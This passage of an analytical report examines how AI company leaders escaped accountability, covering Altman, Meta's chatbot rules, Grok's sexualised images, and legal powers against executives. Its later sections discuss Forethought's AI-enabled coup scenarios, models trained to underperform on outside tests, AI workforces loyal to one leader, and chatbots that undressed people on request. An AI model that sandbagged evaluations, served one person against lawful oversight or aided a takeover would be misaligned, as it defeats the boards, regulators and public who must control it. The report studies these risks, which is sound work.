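There is good evidence in Altman's favor. The directors who heard WilmerHale's findings in March 2024 backed him unanimously. Bret Taylor, the chair, testified at the trial that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had listed them in a note before the board updated its policy. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Even Farrow, after months of listening to people call Altman a liar, told WNYC Studios that he tended to see Altman as less Machiavellian than his harshest critics did, and as someone beginning to reckon with the costs of wanting to please everybody.

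A reasonable director could read the whole *New Yorker* article and conclude that Altman had been a slippery manager who should be supervised more closely, and many chief executives have kept their jobs after worse conduct.

But other well-informed people reached the opposite conclusion. Sutskever had worked with Altman for years and collected examples for more than a year before voting to dismiss him. Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Both men eventually left, as did Murati, and two other directors who had voted with Sutskever lost their seats in the settlement. OpenAI's current directors and executives are therefore mostly people who stayed or whom the company chose after Altman had won. Their confidence in him may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the critics were wrong.

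The merits of the allegations also cannot explain what happened in 2023. The board had not shown the evidence to most of the employees who signed the letter, so they based their judgment on the directors' silence and the danger to the company. Farrow takes the allegations seriously but also thinks the old board handled the dismissal badly and was not open enough about its reasons.

The charitable explanation is more convincing for April 2026. By then investors and the public could read the evidence, and nobody had proved an act so serious that a board would clearly have had to respond. But entrenchment would also have kept Altman in his job, so the fact that he stayed doesn't show which explanation is right. A written report from WilmerHale would have helped by letting outsiders compare what the directors knew with what they decided.

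## xAI and Meta's chatbots: reports followed by action from prosecutors and regulators

Conflict-of-interest rules gave officials a way to look into Altman's investments. Officials can act much more easily on stories about children and sexual material, because almost every country has laws on the subject and few politicians want to defend the company. Reporters published such stories about Meta's chatbots in 2025, and about Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, in 2025 and 2026. Authorities on three continents responded. Both companies changed their products, but Zuckerberg and Musk kept their posts.

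### Meta's secret rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document about what the company's chatbots could say. The rules let the chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information and help users make racist arguments, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried the story. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says in its case collection *Anonymous Sources* that the source was an anonymous employee. The document was about 200 pages long, and Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it.

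Meta changed the rules before Reuters published the story. It confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after the reporter sent questions earlier that month. Senator Edward J. Markey, in a letter, accused the company of leaving the rules alone until Reuters exposed them. Markey had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, but he couldn't ask about the rules because he hadn't seen them. The reporter could quote them, so Meta had to either defend them publicly or drop them.

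Later that month Meta restricted teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity. A spokesperson admitted that the old guidelines were inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether while it worked on a new version.

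Officials also acted quickly, but their tools were weak. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the day after the story and demanded documents. Ten days later, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. None of these steps restricted what a chatbot could say.

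AIWI lists all three as results of the story. That is convincing for the Senate inquiry, which was about the leaked rules, but the FTC had other reasons to act, since parents had already sued two other chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children.

The clearest binding rule is California's SB 243. Since January 2026 it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content for minors, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, before the Reuters story, so the story did not prompt it. But the story probably made the bill harder to oppose, and the governor signed it two months after the story was published.

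Nobody at the top of Meta lost their job. Zuckerberg's votes protected him, though no authority had asked for his removal anyway.

### What Grok did and who had warned about it

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

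In early February, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, explained how this had happened. It drew on documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children. X's filters mostly caught such material by matching it against a database of known images, which would not include an image Grok had just made. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three members for most of 2025. Three senior people who oversaw safety announced in early December that they were leaving.

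One worker estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone. Musk, who had been pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, said he knew of no naked images of minors and blamed occasional "adversarial hacking".

Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app charts. Unlike Uber's investors, xAI's could see that the scandal coincided with growth.

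X first limited image generation to paying users. By 15 January it had announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothes, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters reporters then tested the new restrictions and still obtained sexualised images of people without their consent. However, xAI started recruiting for its safety team.

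### The investigations at the end of 2026

| Authority | Began | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | Early 2025; added Grok's images in January 2026 | Searched X's office in February; asked judges in May to put Musk under formal investigation |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | January 2026 | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | 12 January 2026 | Still open in October, with no provisional finding |
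| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Opened a formal investigation |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Filed lawsuits |

The French case is the only one in the table aimed at Musk personally. He ignored a summons for 20 April. On 7 May prosecutors handed the inquiry to investigating judges and asked them to place him, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a criminal trial. If Musk stays away, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). A French court could make it risky for Musk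 to visit Europe, but it would struggle to imprison him while he is in the United States, and it cannot dismiss him from an American company.

Ofcom moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to reply and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), but it was still collecting evidence nine months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, an issue not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has explained that it cannot investigate the illegal images people make with the separate Grok app because of how the law treats chatbots.

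Ofcom can also ask a court to block a site in Britain or cut off its payments and advertising. This is slow, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee from the head of online safety at Ofcom. Ofcom has to show that the company is still breaking the law, and even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. A company that changes its product soon after an inquiry opens, as X did within three days, therefore makes the strongest penalty much harder to use. Griffiths suggested a new power to order urgent temporary changes directly.

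The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). Politis' *'X' Rated* puts the maximum fine at 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its verification ticks, in an older case that had taken two years. The EU has also changed its AI law, which has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

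Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue SpaceX, xAI's parent, over Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both cases rely on consumer protection law, Chen (2026) reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office accuses the company of advertising its products as safe while knowingly failing to protect people. SpaceX replied that users had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). Musk was still SpaceX's chief executive when the states sued.

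### Did the stories cause the investigations?

The *Washington Post* story is very unlikely to have led to the French police search, although AIWI lists the search among the story's consequences. The story appeared on 2 February, and the police arrived the next day with Europol, the EU's police agency. *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that French authorities had been investigating X since early 2025, after complaints from legislators. Prosecutors added Grok's images to the investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament wrote to them, as itmania.hu reported at the time in *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The *Post* article also reports that California, Britain and the EU had already opened inquiries.

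News coverage helped start some of these actions. Ofcom says it acted after "widespread reports" of what Grok was doing. But those reports described images that anyone could see on X, and Musk had appeared to encourage the trend in his own posts. Little of this coverage revealed anything that a company's leadership wanted to hide.

An earlier Business Insider story, from September 2025, did reveal something hidden. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told the publication about users' requests for sexual images of children, and some said Grok had produced such images. AIWI credits the report with prompting criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. It may have made officials more alert, but the French prosecutors added Grok to their case only after the images had spread in public more than three months later.

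At Meta, by contrast, the rules were secret, and the Senate inquiry could hardly have begun without the leak. Inside information may still matter in the Grok cases, because Virginia says the company "knowingly" failed to protect people. If managers received warnings and ignored them, that would be good evidence for the claim, and the state can use its lawsuit to demand the messages that former employees described to the *Post*.

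### What authorities could do about misuse by the leaders themselves

In both cases the harm came from a product the public could use. The chief executive in the earlier example kept her strongest model to herself, used it for an ally's campaign and told the board it was in safety testing. If a newspaper published the engineer's files, officials would have the following powers.

| Law | Trigger | Power | Maximum penalty | Remove an executive or halt a system? |
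|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer breaks its published safety plan, fails to report a critical safety incident or misstates catastrophic risk | Attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Neither |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures | Attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Neither |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | A developer fails to assess or reduce serious risks, or to report serious incidents | European Commission can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can take a model off the EU market; cannot remove an executive |
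| US securities law | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | SEC can sue; Justice Department can prosecute | Fines as large as the gain from the fraud; 20 years in prison | A court can bar someone from running a public company; cannot normally halt a system |
| State consumer law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Attorneys general can demand documents and sue | $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia, $25,000 in Oregon | A court can halt the unlawful practice; removal is rare |

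SB 53 was the first American law specifically about frontier models, but it probably would not cover the example. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Tailoring messages to voters does not meet this definition. Large developers must send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they do not have to report who uses a model or for what.

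The same definition limits the protection for sources. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. An engineer who found suspicious accounts and went to a newspaper might qualify on neither count. Older state laws protect employees more widely, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that people who lose their jobs after raising concerns about AI can sue under them in California and New York. Those laws mainly cover complaints to an employer or a public body, so the engineer would be safer going to the attorney general first.

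The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. If a company kept a model for its own use and used it only to influence American voters, the Commission would have little basis to act. Even an order to withdraw the model from Europe would not stop the company from running it in California.

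Securities law is the most direct threat to her job. If the company sold shares while telling investors that nobody was using the model, the SEC could accuse her of fraud and ask a court to bar her from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Her votes would not protect her, because the bar would apply to her personally. The SEC sought such a bar against Musk in the 2018 Tesla case but settled for less. But the bar does not cover private companies, and a lie to her own board is not necessarily a lie to investors.

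Prosecutors might also use an older law that bars companies from contributing to candidates for federal office. If her ally was running for Congress, the model's work could count as an illegal gift to the campaign. A deliberate violation worth $25,000 or more in a year can bring five years in prison. Someone would have to value the model's work, which is difficult when the company has never sold access to the model.

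Courts may count each deceived customer as a separate violation of state consumer law, but 10,000 violations at $2,500 each would cost $25 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. State attorneys general have more influence over OpenAI because of the conditions they attached to its restructuring. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, the attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. That would punish every employee and shareholder for one person's conduct, so it is an unlikely remedy for misuse of a model.

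### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
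- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release would not stop the chief executive in the example, because she never intends to release the model. Evaluators inside the company might notice her accounts without a leak, if they could see who was using the models. The engineer could also talk to them instead of a reporter. But the president can fire the secretary of commerce, so a regulator in that department might struggle to pursue a company that the president wanted to protect.

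### Would the US government want to act?

The federal response to Grok suggests that press exposure might not stop an entrenched leadership. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that American agencies kept adopting the chatbot while allied governments were investigating it. The Energy Department was testing Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before the department had finished its own risk assessment. Shortly after the scandal broke, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, but these events are matters of public record.

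The administration has also criticised foreign regulators. The Record reports that Vice President JD Vance accused the EU's leaders of attacking American companies, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) predicted that the Grok inquiry would bring more complaints from the White House. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order directed officials drafting a national law to leave states' child-safety rules alone, but it did not protect laws like SB 53 in the same way.

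Ordinary enforcement has weakened as well. By March 2026 the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, according to Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, but it awarded just $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, far less than in previous years. Debevoise still warns its clients that the SEC and the Justice Department list AI among their priorities and that a later administration could pursue old frauds.

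Some evidence points the other way. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The FTC also questioned chatbot companies under his administration. And in early 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A senior official threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, according to AIWI. The government can clearly be tough on an AI company when it wants something from the company, in this case fewer limits on how it could use the models.

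State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and voters elect most of them. Both Republicans and Democrats signed the letter after the Meta story. Rankin (2026) notes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the two who sued SpaceX are Democrats. A Republican might have more to lose by suing one of Musk's companies.

If the chief executive in the example had used her model to help the president's party, the SEC and the Justice Department might be the least willing to act against her, even though they would have the strongest powers to do so. A determined state could take some of the same actions on its own. In a civil fraud case brought by New York's attorney general, a judge barred Trump in February 2024 from running a company in the state for three years. An appeals court threw out the financial penalty the next year but left the ban in place.

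## What frontier models would give a leadership that wants to survive exposure

Officials can use their powers against an AI company only if somebody gives them evidence and they are willing to act on it. The company's leaders could affect both by using their best models to look for journalists' sources, argue with the public and do the work of employees who walk out. Only a little of this has happened. The rest is forecast, based in some cases on good experiments and in others on almost no evidence.

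### Finding the source

In February 2026, Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, published by the technology publication The Information, reported that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the system the text of a news article, and the system searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the published facts, identifies who had access to them and suggests possible sources. The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

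Companies have always been able to compare a story with their access records by hand. A model can do this quickly enough to repeat it after every article, and combining several facts quickly shortens the list of suspects. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and a story contains facts from three files, each of which 100 people have opened. If people opened the files independently, only about one employee besides the source would have opened all three (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In practice, colleagues on the same team open the same files, so the list would be longer and most of the people on it would be innocent.

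Reporters can protect a source by leaving out details, but this makes the story easier to deny. Meta had to answer the report on its chatbot rules because the reporter could quote them. The engineer in the earlier example would face the same tradeoff between safety and credibility, because the chief executive, who turned logging off for her own accounts, could leave it on for everyone else's.

### When few people know

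A company in which AI does most of the work would also have fewer potential sources. If n people know about some misconduct and each has an independent chance p of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, a secret known to 200 people has an 87 percent chance of getting out. With ten people the chance is about 10 percent, and with three it is about 3 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees encourage and frighten one another and so don't decide independently.

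Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) predicts that fewer people will have access to the best models, for two reasons. Companies will restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer employees, though a chief executive may be able to demand unmonitored access, for instance by saying it makes her more productive. AI systems may also replace many of the researchers who now need that access to do their jobs.

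The first part of this forecast is plausible today, but the second is further off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

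However, a company still needs researchers even when models speed up their work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. As long as models are weak at this kind of judgement, experienced people must decide what to work on, and they tend to know a lot about what the company's leaders are doing.

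### Before a story appears

Money helped Hungary's government capture much of the press, and it probably matters more than models at the second step. But an AI company could use its models to make a story more expensive to publish, by sending the outlet detailed legal objections to every sentence of a draft within minutes. The outlet's lawyers would have to read them all.

It could also send reporters convincing forgeries. One published forgery would discredit the genuine documents printed beside it. Nixon's White House used one real mistake by the *Washington Post* to cast doubt on a largely true story. Both tactics are speculative.

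### Calling a true story fake

Once a story is out, a leader can claim that the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of making this claim falsely the "liar's dividend". People who know that AI can fake recordings may believe a guilty person who dismisses a real one.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal over offensive remarks by one of four politicians, all of whom had left politics. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician also stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

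Among people who read about a politician's scandal and saw no reply, 44 percent said they would not support the politician. When the politician falsely called the story misinformation, 32 to 34 percent said this. The claim won over some people from every political camp, including supporters of the other party. It gained the politician more support than an apology did, but not significantly more than a plain denial that never mentioned misinformation, so fear of fakes may add little to the effect of a denial.

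Video was much harder to deny. The claim failed in three of four tests against video, and the exception came just after the 2022 elections. Convincing AI video has become far more common since then, so false denials of real video may now work more often. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gain, although that gain was small.

The engineer's files are text, which is the easiest kind of evidence to deny. But the chief executive most needs to convince her directors, who can hire an expert to examine the accounts. A false denial would work better on the public, and it would give friendly directors an excuse to wait. It could also slow down a court, because somebody would have to take the time to answer it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about trials at the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of forgery can help a defendant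 even if it never persuades the judges.

### How far can a chatbot change people's minds?

A company with a popular chatbot might also try to use it to persuade people that the misconduct did not matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how far each persuader moved their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

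| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

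AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Every participant had also agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them, whereas chatbot users normally have not.

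Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without telling them it was trying to. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they had it argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary version for those eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

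The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth of the open one.

The covert version of the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. The arguments also had little effect on the users who did see them. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a long exchange packed with claims. Users found the covert version more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

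Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained. A determined company could go further and train a model to be persuasive. A scandal would also give the chatbot opportunities to persuade that basic income did not. People who had read about the chief executive might ask the company's chatbot whether the story was true, and that exchange would be closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

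But anyone could ask a rival's chatbot the same question and publish both answers. Clumsy attempts are especially easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it.

The chief executive might do better to try to persuade ten directors than millions of users. She could have her best model write a separate case for each director, full of claims they had no time to check. Even if the effect faded within months, it could last long enough to influence a board vote a few days later. Nobody has tested this, and directors who have lawyers to advise them and fortunes at stake may be much harder to persuade than survey participants discussing a policy with a stranger.

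### Governments and investors that need the company

Dependence on their companies already protects some leaders. The president helped bring back Huang while AI shares were falling, and the Pentagon announced that it would put Grok on classified networks while other governments were investigating Grok.

Forethought describes how this dependence could grow. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to become less accountable because they need less tax from their citizens. A government that got much of its revenue from a few AI companies might likewise care less about what voters thought of those companies. If one company had a large technical lead, it might also be the only organisation able to inspect the systems it sold to the armed forces, so a regulator would need help from the people it was investigating.

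The leadership might not be honest about what models it had. Companies can keep their strongest models to themselves, and Forethought warns that someone could train a model to do badly on outside tests on purpose. Investigators who did not know what a model could do would struggle to judge how its owner had misused it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows a much milder version of this problem. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The motive is reasonable, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. A court or legislature could demand the same evidence without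 the company's permission, if it knew what to ask for.

However, a government that needs a company's models may not need its chief executive. As AI takes over more research, investors might worry less about losing a famous founder, because the models would work just as well for a successor. The chief executive would be safest if everyone believed that removing her would interrupt access to the models.

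### A company that could run without its staff

If the board dismisses the leader, other people still have to enforce the dismissal. Davidson and his co-authors argue in Forethought's paper that a loyal AI workforce would make strikes and resignations nearly harmless to her, because AI could do the work of any employees she lost. She could eventually replace the people who had helped her too, and would then no longer owe them anything.

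In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's systems fully automate AI development and then other kinds of work. The company replaces all its employees, invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which they use to neutralise key military and government officials, and then declares himself acting head of state.

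None of this has happened, and according to the paper it would take AI far more advanced than anything available when the paper appeared in April 2025. The scenario also requires more factories and robots than any AI company has, and a government that notices the danger only after they exist. It is easier to imagine a chief executive who needs her company to run without most of its staff for only a few months, until her opponents give up.

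In OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt, the employees' threat to leave protected Sam Altman, the company's leader. If AI systems could have done the employees' work, that threat would have meant much less, and the directors might have been able to hold out against him.

Automation therefore helps whoever controls the systems. If the systems obey whoever holds the post of chief executive, a board can dismiss the incumbent, cancel her account and give her successor a complete workforce the same morning. If they obey her personally, dismissing her may change nothing. Much would depend on who held the passwords and how the systems were trained to handle conflicting orders.

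Forethought expects leaders to push AI systems toward blind loyalty, though it does not expect the systems to be blindly loyal by default. It imagines a company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers refuse because these would reduce productivity. Nobody has broken the law, but the system will carry out orders that the engineers might have refused.

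### What could change during an investigation

Investigations of powerful people often take years, and AI may change a great deal in that time. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

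H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/3.6)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. An investigation that lasted 18 months would span five doublings, and 2⁵ is 32. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so by the end they would be completing tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the earlier cases. It also shows a slower pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives as the trend from 2019 to 2025.

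| Process | Duration | Growth at the fast pace | Growth at the slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori: from the video to his removal | 10 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| The hypothetical investigation | 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| Nixon: from the burglary to his resignation | 26 months | About 150 times | 13 times |
| Najib: from the first report to his election defeat | 34 months | About 700 times | 29 times |

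The larger figures mainly show how risky it is to extend such a curve. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though it does not guarantee another 18 months at that speed.

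A 32-fold increase in task length also would not make a company 32 times more powerful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people read the graph as a forecast of AI replacing office workers in general, although it measures software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. A computer cannot check in the same way whether an argument will persuade a frightened director. Models also fail half the time on tasks at the limit of their time horizon, and a leader relying on them to keep her company alive could hardly risk that.

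The calculation is most useful as a reminder that an investigator's assumptions can become outdated. An investigator might reasonably decide at the start that the company could not survive without its engineers, so their threat to leave would restrain its leaders, but that might no longer be true a year and a half later. Ofcom was still collecting evidence about Grok after nine months, long enough at the fast pace for the time horizon to grow more than fivefold.

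### Reporters and rivals have AI too

Reporters can use much of this technology too. With a public model, they can search thousands of leaked pages or compare a company's statements with its accounts. A model could also point out details in a draft that only a few employees would know, which would help protect the source. Cheap AI may help small organisations most, because they cannot afford large research teams. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about charities and grassroots activists, who could use persuasive AI against much richer opponents.

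A model can help a reporter analyse leaked documents, but it can't search the company's internal messages for misconduct unless someone leaks them. The company can use a model to search those messages for the reporter's source. A reporter would also be wise not to paste confidential files into a chatbot run by the company under investigation.

Competing companies are a stronger check because they have models of similar quality and may gain from a rival's disgrace. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, but several companies clearly had persuasive models. Forethought also thinks the danger of a coup is much lower when there are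 several comparable developers, partly because their systems could monitor one another.

This protection weakens if one company gets well ahead. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. If a company's private model were six months ahead of its rivals' models and the fast pace of progress continued, its time horizon would be about three times as long as theirs. Rivals may also keep quiet about practices they share. If every chief executive in the industry used unreleased models without supervision, none would be eager to expose it.

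### Could the model refuse?

Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and they could also train them to refuse to help a leader escape lawful control. Forethought recommends that models follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or build hidden loyalties into future models. It also recommends that companies log internal use of their models and have people review it, and that models alert independent parties if somebody asks for help with a coup. With these measures in place, the chief executive in the example could not have planned her ally's campaign unobserved.

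There is some evidence that models can refuse politically motivated requests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had declined to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The person was an outside user with no control over the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such operators may use different models at different stages, so a refusal by one may only send the work elsewhere.

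Companies keep versions of their models for internal work that have few safeguards. A chief executive, unlike an outside user, could ask for one of those or order staff to retrain the model. Forethought therefore wants security that works even against the most senior insiders, such as a rule that several people must approve access to an unrestricted model. A chief executive could try to abolish the rule, but the people whose approval it required would see her do it.

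Deciding what to refuse is also difficult. OpenAI's leak search was probably a lawful way to protect company secrets, and a model trained only to obey the law would have no reason to object to it. The same kind of search could protect a trade secret or hide a crime. To tell which, a model would need to know what the leaked document revealed, and it might have only the chief executive's account.

### Chips, power and customers

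An AI company depends on the rest of the economy, even if its models follow only its leadership's instructions. It needs constant electricity, new chips to keep up with its rivals, and customers or investors to pay for both. Uber's investors could force out Kalanick because the company needed their money, and an AI company that spends more than it earns has the same weakness. A court could also order a data centre's owner to switch off the machines, which would work no matter whose instructions the models followed.

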